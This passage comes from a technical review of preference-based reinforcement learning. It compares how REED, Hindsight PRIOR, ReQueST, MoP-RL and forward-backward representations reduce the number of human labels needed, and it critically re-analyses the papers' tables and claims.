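
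| Task, with camera images | Labels | PEBBLE | Altered frames | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| | 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| | 500 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

On Walker-walk with 50 labels, REED triples or quadruples PEBBLE's score, while the substitute task doesn't improve it. With 1,000 labels, the substitute task also quadruples PEBBLE's score. So next-state prediction partly makes up for a lack of labels, whereas a clearer visual representation of the walker helps a lot only once there are enough labels to use it.

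Quadruped-walk is less favourable to the dynamics explanation. There the altered frames bring more than half of REED's gain at 50 labels and about nine tenths of it at 500. Metcalf and colleagues write that REED beats this control regardless of the number of labels, which is true of both walking tasks but not of Cheetah-run, where the control scored 0.14 with 250 labels and distillation 0.07. (No method got past 0.23 on Cheetah-run from images, so it hardly matters who came first.)

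The control also trains less of the reward network than REED does, which might partly explain why REED wins. The frame task trains only the state encoder, whereas next-state prediction also trains the action encoder and the fusion network. A further control that predicts the next state without the action as input would show whether the reward model benefits from knowing what actions do, or only from giving neighbouring moments similar vectors. The existing control was run only on camera images, although the main reported savings come from numerical states.

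### What the changed architecture does by itself

Metcalf and colleagues also ran PEBBLE with REED's separate encoders for states and actions but without next-state prediction.

Changing the architecture made little difference on locomotion. With 250 labels on Walker-walk, PEBBLE scored 0.59 and the changed architecture 0.53, while the two REED versions scored 0.80 and 0.85. On Quadruped-walk, PEBBLE scored 0.53, the changed architecture 0.51 and REED 0.98. The architecture can't explain gains this large. However, the smallest budget in this test was 250 labels, so there is no architecture control at 50 labels, where REED's savings were largest. I would be surprised if the architecture made much difference there.

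The manipulation tasks look completely different:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | New architecture only | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| | 5,000 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| | 20,000 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| | 5,000 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
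| | 20,000 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With 2,500 labels on Button Press, REED reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 2.1 compared with PEBBLE. The new architecture without REED's loss reduces it by a factor of 3.1. On Sweep Into, the factors are 2.7 and 4.8.

REED consists of the architecture plus the loss, so the difference between the last two columns is the effect of learning dynamics. On Button Press, the architecture alone scores higher than REED at every budget, and it also does so for most of the imperfect teachers. Across all six teachers and four budgets, it scores higher in 22 of 24 cases and ties in one. On Sweep Into, the two score about the same when averaged over teachers and budgets (0.37 and 0.38).

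On Button Press with 2,500 labels, the architecture leads REED by 0.09, with a standard error of about 0.11, and PEBBLE by 0.21, with a standard error of 0.10. One such comparison would prove little, but the lead over REED recurs in others. At best, next-state prediction adds nothing on Button Press, and it may do some harm.

Metcalf and colleagues conclude from this test that the architecture performs "on par with or slightly worse than PEBBLE", and that the gains are therefore due to the auxiliary task. Their table supports this conclusion for locomotion but contradicts it for manipulation. REED does need fewer labels than PEBBLE on Button Press and Sweep Into, but that isn't evidence for dynamics-aware rewards. Someone teaching a robot arm from numerical states would do better to separate the encoders and skip the next-state training, which would also save computation.

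Metcalf and colleagues don't discuss why separate encoders help an arm and not a walker, since they don't treat it as a finding. They give two reasons for REED's small gains on the arm tasks. The first is that distillation collapses on these tasks, which leaves only the contrastive version. The second, given in the workshop version of the paper, is that the contrastive task is too easy here. The state includes the goal's position, which differs between episodes, so the network can pick out the true next state by matching the goal, without learning how the arm moves. If so, the network learns to recognise episodes, which is useless for predicting the reward.

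### Steadier rewards, and rewards that a second policy can use

To test their hypothesis that REED makes rewards steadier, Metcalf and colleagues scored every stored transition after each update of the reward model and computed how much each transition's score varied across updates. With few labels, the scores varied less under REED than under PEBBLE. With 500 labels or more, there was little difference, and the two methods' policies also performed more similarly on Walker-walk and Cheetah-run.

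Steadier rewards would help the policy even if the final reward model were no better. So Metcalf and colleagues also froze the finished reward models and trained new policies on them from scratch. Although the reward no longer changed during training, policies trained on REED's reward still did better than those trained on PEBBLE's. Stability therefore can't fully explain REED's advantage, and its final reward model must be better.

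On Walker-walk, the new policies usually did slightly worse than the policy that had learned alongside the reward model. Metcalf and colleagues took this as a sign that both kinds of reward model overfit to the behaviour in their training data. On Quadruped-walk, new policies trained on REED's reward did better than the original ones when the reward model had received more than 200 labels, and they learned faster than policies trained on the true reward. This surprised Metcalf and colleagues, but it fits the scores above 1 in the first table and suggests that REED's reward gives useful credit earlier than the true reward does.

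This test does not show how the reward became better. In REED's original run, the teacher labelled clips from a better policy, and next-state training changed which pairs the ensemble disagreed on. The frozen reward model reflects both of these changes. Training both kinds of reward network on the same fixed set of labelled clips and comparing the resulting policies could separate the effects.

### From camera images

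Preference learning from 50-by-50-pixel images is much harder, and PEBBLE mostly fails at it on locomotion. On Quadruped-walk, PEBBLE scores 0.28 with 50 labels and 0.23 with 500, while REED scores 0.53 to 0.56 with 50. (Metcalf and colleagues give PEBBLE's 500-label score as 36% in their discussion, which disagrees with their table.) REED with 50 labels beats PEBBLE with 1,000 on both walking tasks, so formally it reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of more than 20. I don't think that number means much, because PEBBLE does no better on Quadruped-walk with ten times as many labels, so a shortage of labels isn't what limits it there.

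The manipulation tasks give more usable figures, because PEBBLE does improve with more labels on some of them. On Button Press, contrastive REED with 2,500 labels matches PEBBLE's performance with 10,000, so it needs a quarter of the labels. On Drawer Open, it needs an eighth, matching PEBBLE with 20,000. On Window Open, distillation REED with 5,000 labels matches PEBBLE with 20,000. Drawer Close is so easy that PEBBLE scores 0.93 with the smallest budget, and on Sweep Into no method scores above 0.12.

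On Button Press from images, distillation does much better than the contrastive version (0.58 versus 0.42 with 20,000 labels). These results support the prediction Metcalf and colleagues made in the workshop version, that on Meta-World REED would work better with images than with numerical states. But neither control covers the image-based manipulation tasks. Given the architecture's effect on numerical states, we can't simply credit the dynamics with the fourfold or eightfold saving in labels here.

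### Teachers who give wrong answers

Metcalf and colleagues say that REED's benefits are "especially pronounced" with teachers who give incorrect labels. I don't see this in the label savings with the mistake teacher. With 50 labels from this teacher, REED reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 2 to 4 on each of the three locomotion tasks, compared with 3.5 to 13 for distillation with the oracle. On Walker-walk, both versions of REED score 0.44 with the mistake teacher, down from 0.62 and 0.66 with the oracle.

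The results with the stochastic teacher support the claim better. On Quadruped-walk, PEBBLE needs 2,000 labels from this teacher to reach 0.56, and distillation reaches it with 50. That would be a 40-fold saving, but PEBBLE's curve is again nearly flat, rising only from 0.36 to 0.48 between 50 and 1,000 labels. On the other two tasks, the savings are between 2.4-fold and 7.3-fold, about the same as with the oracle.

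It makes sense that REED should help less against flipped labels than against scarce ones. Training on next-state prediction can lead the network to represent two strides as similar, so that one label serves for both. If that label is wrong, it is wrong for both. More correct labels can outweigh the error, but a teacher who has given only 50 answers hasn't supplied many. In the workshop version, Metcalf and colleagues named a study with human teachers as a next step. The conference version still uses only scripted teachers, so it's unknown how many labels REED saves with people, whose mistakes are probably not spread evenly over the questions.

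### Much smaller gains with PrefPPO

Metcalf and colleagues also added REED to PrefPPO, a version of Christiano and colleagues' method that trains the policy with PPO, an on-policy algorithm. On Walker-walk with 50 labels, REED raises PrefPPO's score from 0.51 to 0.58, a saving of 1.4. With 200 labels, it lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.78 or 0.81. On Cheetah-run, it makes no consistent difference.

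Quadruped-walk is again the exception. With 50 labels, PrefPPO scores 0.68 alone, 0.90 with REED's distillation loss, and 1.2 with its contrastive loss. Without REED, PrefPPO needs 1,000 labels to reach 0.90. On Button Press and Sweep Into, PrefPPO scores at most 0.23 with or without REED, so REED saves no labels on those tasks.

Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to PrefPPO's slow learning, which fills the buffer with similar transitions and leaves next-state prediction little to learn from. That explanation fits the results on the robot arm but not on the quadruped, where PrefPPO gains a lot from REED. Whatever the cause, REED's savings on Walker-walk and Cheetah-run depend on the algorithm it is added to.

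### REED against SURF, RUNE and MRN

Three other methods extend PEBBLE to save labels, and Metcalf and colleagues ran all of them on the same tasks. SURF adds pseudo-labels for unlabelled clips. RUNE, from *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), gives the agent a bonus for visiting states where the ensemble's reward predictions differ. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes MRN as tuning the reward model to the agent's value estimates in an outer loop around the policy's training.

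At 50 labels, interpolation on PEBBLE's curve gives these savings:

| Task | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive | SURF | RUNE | MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 7.3 | 6.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Cheetah-run | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 | below 1 | 1.6 |
| Quadruped-walk | 13 | 19 or below 1 | 3.3 | 2.8 | below 1 or 19 |

REED is clearly ahead on Walker-walk. On Cheetah-run, SURF saves nearly as many labels as REED without learning any dynamics. On Quadruped-walk, the ranking depends on which method the 0.83 belongs to, and REED, RUNE and MRN all score 1.1 with 500 labels.

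Other results at 500 labels raise doubts about how well the competitors were set up. On Cheetah-run, SURF scores 0.56, RUNE 0.61 and MRN 0.80, all below PEBBLE's 0.86, although each adds something to PEBBLE. Metcalf and colleagues used the settings from the original papers, which may not suit this task. REED, with settings chosen for the task, scores 0.88 and 0.94.

On the manipulation tasks, SURF and contrastive REED perform about equally well. REED leads on Button Press with 2,500 labels (0.49 to 0.40), and SURF leads slightly in the other three comparisons. With 2,500 labels, the changed architecture without any extra loss beats both methods on each task, scoring 0.58 on Button Press and 0.33 on the other. It would be interesting to test SURF with the same change. Metcalf and colleagues say that REED, SURF, RUNE and MRN can be combined, but they didn't try it.

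### Evidence from other groups

In Ni and colleagues' tests on six Meta-World tasks, MRN's average success rate was almost the same as PEBBLE's, but MRN was at least 20 percentage points better on two tasks and 22 points worse on two others. Whatever MRN's true score on Quadruped-walk, an advantage on one robot is therefore weak evidence of an advantage on another.

Several later papers could have measured REED again but used other baselines. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) covers all three of REED's locomotion tasks and compares its method with PEBBLE, SURF and QPA. *PB$^2$* (2025) uses PEBBLE, RUNE, QPA and RIME, a method for noisy labels. Even *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), which shares an author, Metcalf, with the REED paper, compares against PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and MRN. These papers neither confirm nor contradict REED's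 figures, so the savings calculated above come from one group's runs.

*Preference VLM* (2025) independently supports the underlying idea. It adapts a pretrained vision-language model to judge a robot's behaviour, training it on both human preferences and inverse dynamics. Without the inverse-dynamics loss, performance declined as the policy improved, apparently because the preference labels came from an earlier, clumsier policy and the model had trouble judging the new behaviour. With the loss, performance stayed stable. The network and the dynamics task both differ from REED's, so this result can't confirm a saving of 4 or 13. But it suggests that learning about dynamics helps a reward model judge behaviour that no label covers, including on robot-arm problems, where REED's own controls failed to show this benefit.

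## Dynamics models that assign credit or propose queries: Hindsight PRIOR and its relatives

REED encodes dynamics in the layers of the reward network, while other methods keep the dynamics model separate. Hindsight PRIOR uses a separate model to estimate which steps of a labelled clip deserve credit for the teacher's choice. ReQueST and MoP-RL use one to generate the clips that the teacher judges. Hindsight PRIOR probably reduces the number of labels needed, though by less than REED does. ReQueST and MoP-RL mainly reduce the amount of environment interaction needed, rather than the number of labels.

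### Sharing out the return within a clip

A preference label affects every step of a segment equally, so it doesn't identify which step led to the preference. Verma and Metcalf's *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* estimates this with a transformer, a network whose attention weights set how strongly a prediction draws on each earlier step. These weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The transformer reads a labelled segment and predicts the next state, which gives every step $t$ a weight $\alpha_t$ (averaged over the network's layers, with the weights for state and action added together). It trains on the policy's own buffer and needs no labels or extra experience.

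The method then takes the segment's predicted return $\hat G = \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t)$ and shares it out in proportion to the weights. Each step's share is a target for its score, and an auxiliary loss penalises the distance from it:

$$L_{prior} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha_t \hat G\big)^2, \qquad L = L_{CE} + \lambda L_{prior}$$

$L_{CE}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss on the labels. The constant $\lambda$ is meant to bring the two losses to the same scale, and Verma and Metcalf set it to 5 for locomotion and 1,000 for Meta-World.

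This example reuses the invented stride from the first section, with a total of 1.5. Step 2, when the foot pushes off, gets half of the attention. The teacher prefers this clip, and $\lambda$ is 5.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Attention weight | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Target | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Push from the label | +0.27 | +0.27 | +0.27 | +0.27 |
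| Push from the auxiliary loss | −0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.625 |
| Both together | +0.14 | +1.14 | +0.14 | −0.36 |

If training treats the targets as fixed, the auxiliary pushes sum to zero, so they move reward between steps without changing the clip's total. Step 4 loses reward even though it is in the preferred clip.

The auxiliary loss contains no information about which behaviour is good. A reward of zero everywhere makes the loss zero, because the return and all the targets are then zero too. When Verma and Metcalf made $\lambda$ very large, the agent learned nothing, which confirmed that labels remain essential.

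The targets can also have the wrong sign, because attention weights are never negative and every target therefore has the same sign as the clip's total. The invented fall had scores of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.0, a total of 0.5. If the torso tips over in step 2 and that step gets 0.6 of the attention, its target is 0.3, so the auxiliary loss raises the score of the step that made the teacher reject the clip. If all four scores had been lower by 0.5, the total would be −1.5 and the target for the tip −0.9, so the loss would correctly lower its score. But comparisons of equally long clips can't distinguish these two reward functions, because the constant cancels. This ambiguity is harmless in PEBBLE, but here it can change the sign of the targets. In practice, scores start near zero and the labels push those of rejected clips down, so many rejected clips will end up with negative totals, but this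 isn't guaranteed.

### The precursor on a grid

An earlier version of the method had a partial safeguard against this. Verma and Metcalf (2022), in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, pointed out that a clip may be preferred only because something bad happened in the other one, in which case its own steps should get no special credit. They trained a second network to predict the teacher's label from both clips together and measured how sensitive its prediction was to each step. They used these sensitivities as a second set of targets, forcing those for the rejected clip to be negative or zero. The 2024 method drops this second set and keeps only the attention weights.

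The precursor also computed its weights on symbols, which are true-or-false statements about the state such as "at the top edge", on the assumption that people judge behaviour in such terms. On an 8-by-8 grid where the agent must reach the opposite corner, it recovered a suitable reward from 40 comparisons. PEBBLE needed 96, or 2.4 times as many.

Restricting the range of the learned reward is simpler and gets much of the same benefit. With 40 labels, PEBBLE gave positive rewards everywhere, whereas the true rewards were negative and approached zero near the goal. When Verma and Metcalf restricted the output of both reward models to between −1 and 0, both led to the optimal policy. The precursor's reward was still closer in shape to the true one (a distance of 0.54 against PEBBLE's 0.82), but much of PEBBLE's difficulty in producing a good policy had come from a constant added to every reward,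 which comparisons don't reveal.

### Does the most predictive step decide the preference?

Verma and Metcalf draw on psychology to justify using the attention weights. People who evaluate behaviour attend selectively to the moments that sum up what happened, and Verma and Metcalf assume that a dynamics model needs the same moments to predict what follows. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, their transformer attended to the point where the character leaps off a platform towards a rope. This fits their assumption, since the launch determines where the character lands, and a person judging the jump would probably look there too.

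It fits the robot tasks less well. In a simulator whose state includes positions and velocities, the last state and action are enough to predict the next state. A perfect predictor could put all its attention on the last step, and the method would then assign the entire return to that step. The weights on earlier steps depend on how a particular transformer happens to make its prediction. Verma and Metcalf report that the steps the transformer attends to overlap with those that matter for the task, but they judged this by looking at examples.

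The assumption fails when the event that mattered to the teacher was brief and didn't affect the robot's later motion. Suppose an arm carries a cup across a table and in step 3 brushes a person's face with its elbow. The arm moves on as before, so step 3 helps little in predicting where it ends up, and the weights for the four steps might be 0.4, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.25. The teacher rejects the clip because of the touch. If the reward model gives the clip a total of −1, the targets are −0.4, −0.3, −0.05 and −0.25, so the touch gets a twentieth of the blame and the harmless approach gets most of it. Further labels could correct this by showing the same approach without the touch, but the auxiliary loss would keep pushing the predicted rewards back toward the same split, so the method could need more labels than PEBBLE.

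Verma and Metcalf concede that their method relies on the states weighted heavily by the world model also being important to the person, and that people differ in which states they find important. One alternative they discuss is the Preference Transformer (2023), which learns a weight for each step from the preference labels. It could in principle give the touch a high weight, but it has to learn both the weights and the reward from the same labels.

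The experiments don't test the psychological claim, because the scripted teacher adds up the true reward over every step with equal weight and so has no selective attention for the transformer to match. If the method works with this teacher, it must be for another reason, perhaps that predictive steps tend to carry more of the benchmark's reward.

### Hindsight PRIOR against four other methods

Verma and Metcalf ran Hindsight PRIOR, PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and MRN on six Meta-World tasks and three locomotion tasks, with five runs each. On a given task, every method got the same number of labels, which ranged from 400 to 10,000 on Meta-World and was either 100 or 1,000 on locomotion. The scores below are normalised success rates for Meta-World and normalised returns for locomotion (the last three rows), averaged over training.

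| Task | PEBBLE | RUNE | MRN | SURF | Hindsight PRIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep Into | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Window Open | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Drawer Open | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Door Unlock | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Button Press | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Door Open | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Cheetah-run | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
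| Walker-walk | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Quadruped-walk | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Hindsight PRIOR performs best on all six manipulation tasks. Verma and Metcalf write that it matches or exceeds the baselines on every task, but SURF outperforms it on Walker-walk. PEBBLE matches it on Quadruped-walk.

According to the abstract, the method recovers 20% more reward on Meta-World and 15% more on locomotion. These figures match the gains over the average of the four baselines. The gains over the best baseline in each suite are about 18% and 7%. Verma and Metcalf call both gains statistically significant. This is plausible for Meta-World, where the method leads on every task. For locomotion, a paired test against PEBBLE on the three task averages above gives a p-value of about 0.2. Verma and Metcalf report 0.008, which together with their test statistic implies nine pairs,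 matching neither the number of tasks nor the number of runs.

Hindsight PRIOR claims to reach 80% success on Meta-World "with as little as half the amount of feedback". (The conference abstract made the stronger claim of half the data.) However, each method got one fixed budget per task, so the experiments don't show how PEBBLE does with twice as many labels. The claim seems to rest on the learning curves. Labels arrive every 5,000 steps, so a method that succeeds earlier in training has received fewer of them by then. On Door Open, Hindsight PRIOR reached 100% success after about 350,000 steps, compared with about 550,000 without it. If labels were still arriving at a steady rate, training without it took about 1.6 times as many labels.

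With this way of counting, a policy that learns faster from the same reward model would appear to need fewer labels, because it succeeds earlier. Some budgets also ran out early. With 10 labels every 5,000 steps, a budget of 400 runs out after about 200,000 steps of feedback, and from then on a faster method saves only experience. A factor of 2 is therefore the best case on one or more manipulation tasks, and it still needs a test with varied budgets.

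### How it compares with REED

Verma and Metcalf didn't compare Hindsight PRIOR with REED or combine the two, although Metcalf worked on both. Nothing obvious prevents combining them, since REED trains the layers below the reward and Hindsight PRIOR adds a target for the reward itself.

On Walker-walk with 100 labels, Hindsight PRIOR raised PEBBLE's score by 0.14, while REED raised it by 0.34 to 0.44. On the PEBBLE curve that Metcalf and colleagues measured, a gain of 0.14 at about this level is equivalent to using 1.6 to 1.8 times as many labels, and REED's gain is equivalent to using 4 to 7 times as many. This comparison is rough because PEBBLE itself scored 0.46 with 100 labels in one set of experiments and 0.34 in the other, a difference nearly as large as Hindsight PRIOR's gain.

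### Do the attention weights matter?

To test whether any redistribution would work as well, Verma and Metcalf gave every step the same weight, which pulls all the scores in a clip towards their average. Uniform weighting did about as well as PEBBLE or slightly better, but worse than the attention weights, so the attention weights do seem to help.

They then tried to amplify the differences between weights by rescaling the weights to run from 0 to 1 and applying a softmax (which exponentiates the numbers and divides by their sum). The results hardly changed, and they concluded that exaggerating the differences between steps is unnecessary. But after this operation the largest weight is always $e$, or about 2.7, times the smallest, so it exaggerates the differences only if the weights were nearly equal to begin with. In the stride example, weights of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.16, 0.43,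 0.26 and 0.16, which is flatter than before. Either the transformer's attention was almost uniform, or the method tolerates a good deal of flattening, and reporting the actual weights would settle which.

Another control tested whether awareness of dynamics helps without redistribution. It used an auxiliary loss to make the distance between two encodings reflect the difference in their rewards and in the states that follow. It performed marginally better than PEBBLE but worse than Hindsight PRIOR. REED would have been a more informative control, because its dynamics training is known to help a lot on some tasks.

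Adding SURF's pseudo-labels to Hindsight PRIOR brought no real gain. On Window Open, Hindsight PRIOR with a fifth of its labels wrong still beat PEBBLE with perfect labels. This result may not carry over to tasks such as Button Press, because Hindsight PRIOR's lead over PEBBLE on Window Open was already its second largest among the manipulation tasks, after Sweep Into.

### ReQueST: asking about behaviour that never happened

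Disagreement sampling can only pick from clips in the buffer. If the robot has never gone near the stairs, no question will be about stairs. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, remove this limit with a learned model of the environment. Their system, ReQueST, searches for an imaginary trajectory $\tau$ that would be useful to ask about:

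$$\tau_{query} = \arg\max_\tau \; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

The first term measures how useful the trajectory is. The second is the trajectory's log-probability under the learned model, which keeps the trajectory realistic. ReQueST uses four versions of $J$ in turn, which favour ensemble disagreement, the highest predicted reward (to catch behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly), the lowest predicted reward (to learn about dangers), and novelty.

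In one test, an agent trained in the lower left corner of a square and then had to start from the upper right, close to a trap. Methods that used labels only for real behaviour did not learn about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe state, although the agent had visited none of them.

When the agent started from the same place in training and in the test, ReQueST did no better than these baselines and sometimes did worse, so its advantage over them in that experiment came from the change of starting point. A fairer test of the queries compared ReQueST with a baseline that drew random trajectories from the same learned model. ReQueST learned faster than this baseline on the square and on recognising handwritten digits, and clearly did better on a car-racing game. Disagreement contributed on the first two tasks, but on car racing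 the most valuable queries were those with the lowest predicted reward, which showed the car leaving the road.

None of this saves labels in the sense used so far. The simulated users marked every transition as good, unsafe or neutral, so a 50-step clip requires 50 labels. Reddy and colleagues say comparisons would work in principle but didn't try them.

### What the model costs in human time

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran ReQueST with real people. The agent had to collect apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Some people first explored the arena to provide data for the dynamics model. Others then watched imagined clips and drew a curve of how well the agent was doing at each moment.

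Exploration took 160 person-hours and the curves took 10. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, and at that rate 160 hours is enough for more than 100,000 comparisons. This makes the method a very poor way to save human effort on a single task. More curves wouldn't have helped much, since performance levelled off after about 250 of the 700.

The effort made training safer. The agent fell 3 to 20 times less often during training than an ordinary agent, and nearly all of its falls were mistakes by the human explorers. It ate two of the three apples on average, whereas the ordinary agent ate all three but fell more than 900 times while learning. For a real robot working near an edge, the added safety may well be worth 160 hours of effort.

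### MoP-RL: equal labels, less practice

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to ordinary comparisons. Its agent, MoP-RL, plans at each step instead of using a trained policy. It simulates many action sequences in the dynamics model, scores them with the reward model, and samples new sequences around the best ones. After a few rounds, it takes the first action of the resulting plan.

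The discarded plans make good queries. Early rounds contain nearly random behaviour and later rounds contain the behaviour the reward model currently scores highest, so the plans are varied and also relevant to what the agent will do next, which old clips in PEBBLE's buffer often aren't. MoP-RL picks the pairs with the highest information gain, which is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction minus the average entropy of its members' predictions. For the shuffle and the slow walk in the earlier table of invented predictions, the gain is 0.26 bits. For the two nearly identical strides it is below 0.001 bits, so MoP-RL skips them, as disagreement sampling does.

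Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, giving both methods the same number of labels from a scripted teacher. A rollout is one run of the robot in the environment.

| Task | Method | Labels | Rollouts before any labels | Rollouts during reward learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | PEBBLE | 60 | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
| | MoP-RL | 60 | 1,000 | 30 | 100% success |
| Maze from images | PEBBLE | 1,000 | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% success |
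| | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 25% success |
| Scratching an itch | PEBBLE | 80 | 150 | 100 | Reward of −46 |
| | MoP-RL | 80 | 2,500 | 8 | Reward of −27 |

MoP-RL outperforms PEBBLE with the same number of labels on the last two tasks, but without PEBBLE's results at larger label budgets, we cannot estimate how many labels it saves. Some of the advantage may come from planning rather than from how the reward was learned.

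Demonstrations improved MoP-RL further. With two demonstrations, it solved the first maze after 18 rollouts, and with ten, its success rate on the image maze rose to 69%. The agent imitates the demonstrations inside the dynamics model while adding more and more random actions, and a program ranks the noisier attempts as worse. These pseudo-labels require no answers from the teacher, though someone must still provide the demonstrations.

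Even the saving in experience depends on whether one counts the rollouts collected before any labels. In the first maze, MoP-RL needs 30 rollouts and PEBBLE needs 200 without them, but the totals are 1,030 and 350 with them. Liu and colleagues point out that one dynamics model can serve many users and tasks. If PEBBLE explores afresh for each task, MoP-RL needs fewer rollouts in total from the fourth task on. The teacher would still have to give 60 answers per task with either method.

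## Representations of long-run dynamics learned before any labels: FB-PbRL

MoP-RL learns its dynamics model before the teacher gives any labels, but it still has to plan every step for each new reward. FB-PbRL also learns policies in advance. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, trained a network on unlabelled experience to predict where each of a large family of policies leads in the long run. The method then uses the labels to select the policy that the teacher wants. With 2,000 labels, their walker earned three times the return of one trained with disagreement sampling. Much of this gap probably comes from better policy training, which would help with any number of labels, and the experiments only partly separate this effect from that of learning more from each label.

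### Future visits on a three-state chain

The successor measure of a policy is the amount of time an agent following it will spend in each state from now on. Each step of delay multiplies the weight of a visit by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$M^\pi(s, s') = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s' \mid s_0 = s, \pi)$$

Imagine three rooms in a row. In rooms 1 and 2 the agent can stay or move right, and it can never leave room 3. Let $\gamma$ be 0.5, and let the policy be to move right whenever possible. An agent that starts in room 1 is there now, which counts 1. It is in room 2 one step later, which counts 0.5, and in room 3 ever after, which counts 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5. The first three columns of numbers give these totals for each starting room:

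| Start | Visits to room 1 | Visits to room 2 | Visits to room 3 | Value if only room 3 pays | Value if only room 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Room 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Room 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The visit counts don't depend on any reward. Multiplying each count by the reward in that room and adding up the products gives the policy's value function, which is the expected discounted return from each starting state. The last two columns show the result for a reward of 1 in a single room. If the reward changes, the value function can be recalculated from the same counts without collecting new experience.

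We can also use these counts to compare actions. If the agent in room 2 stays for one step before moving right, its visits change from (0, 1, 1) to (0, 1.5, 0.5). When only room 3 gives reward, staying lowers the return from 1 to 0.5. When only room 2 gives reward, staying raises the return from 1 to 1.5, so always moving right is the wrong policy for that reward. The better policy has a different table of visits, so a method that handles every reward needs the tables of many policies.

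Yang and colleagues used discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, which put most of the weight on the next 50 to 100 steps, whereas REED usually predicts one step ahead.

### The forward-backward factorisation

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, compress all these tables into two networks. They index the policies by a vector $z$ of $d$ numbers and approximate each policy's successor measure by an inner product:

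$$M^{\pi_z}(s, a, s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s'), \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

The backward features $B(s')$ describe state $s'$ as a destination. The forward features $F(s,a,z)$ describe where the agent is heading if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi_z$. The factor $\rho(s')$ is the share of the training data in state $s'$.

Given a reward $r$, the program averages the backward features over the data, weighted by reward:

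$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\big[r(s)\,B(s)\big]$$

Multiplying the successor measure by the reward and summing over states then gives $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi_{z_r}$ from then on. By definition, $\pi_{z_r}$ picks the action with the highest such value, so changing any single action can't improve it. A policy with this property is optimal. Touati and Ollivier prove that an exact factorisation gives an optimal policy for every bounded reward.

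The factorisation is exact on the chain if $B$ gives each room its own unit vector. Apart from a constant due to $\rho$, $F$ is then a row of visit counts and $z$ is the list of rewards. If the vectors have fewer entries than there are states, they usually lose some information. For example, if $B$ is a single number, 1 in room 3 and 0 elsewhere, a reward only in room 2 gives $z = 0$, and every action looks equally good. Touati and Ollivier found that compression preserved long-range behaviour but blurred rewards locally. Yang and colleagues used vectors with 100 entries for the walker and for PointMass, a maze task, and 50 for the other simulated robots.

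Pre-training needs only transitions. The discounted visits from the current state equal one visit to that state plus $\gamma$ times the visits from the next state. The program draws a random $z$ and adjusts $F$ and $B$ until the two sides of this equation roughly agree, then repeats with other values of $z$. The target changes during training because $F$ depends on the policy and the policy depends on $F$. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) calls this a circular dependency and proposes a simpler method.

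An auxiliary loss pushes the average of $B(s)B(s)^\top$ towards the identity matrix, so that the features are uncorrelated and have the same scale. This also prevents the representation from collapsing to a constant vector, which can't meet that target.

Yang and colleagues pre-trained one model per robot on 5 million transitions from an agent that had explored by seeking novelty. This took about 20 hours, and they then used the model for all of that robot's tasks.

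### How a label selects a policy

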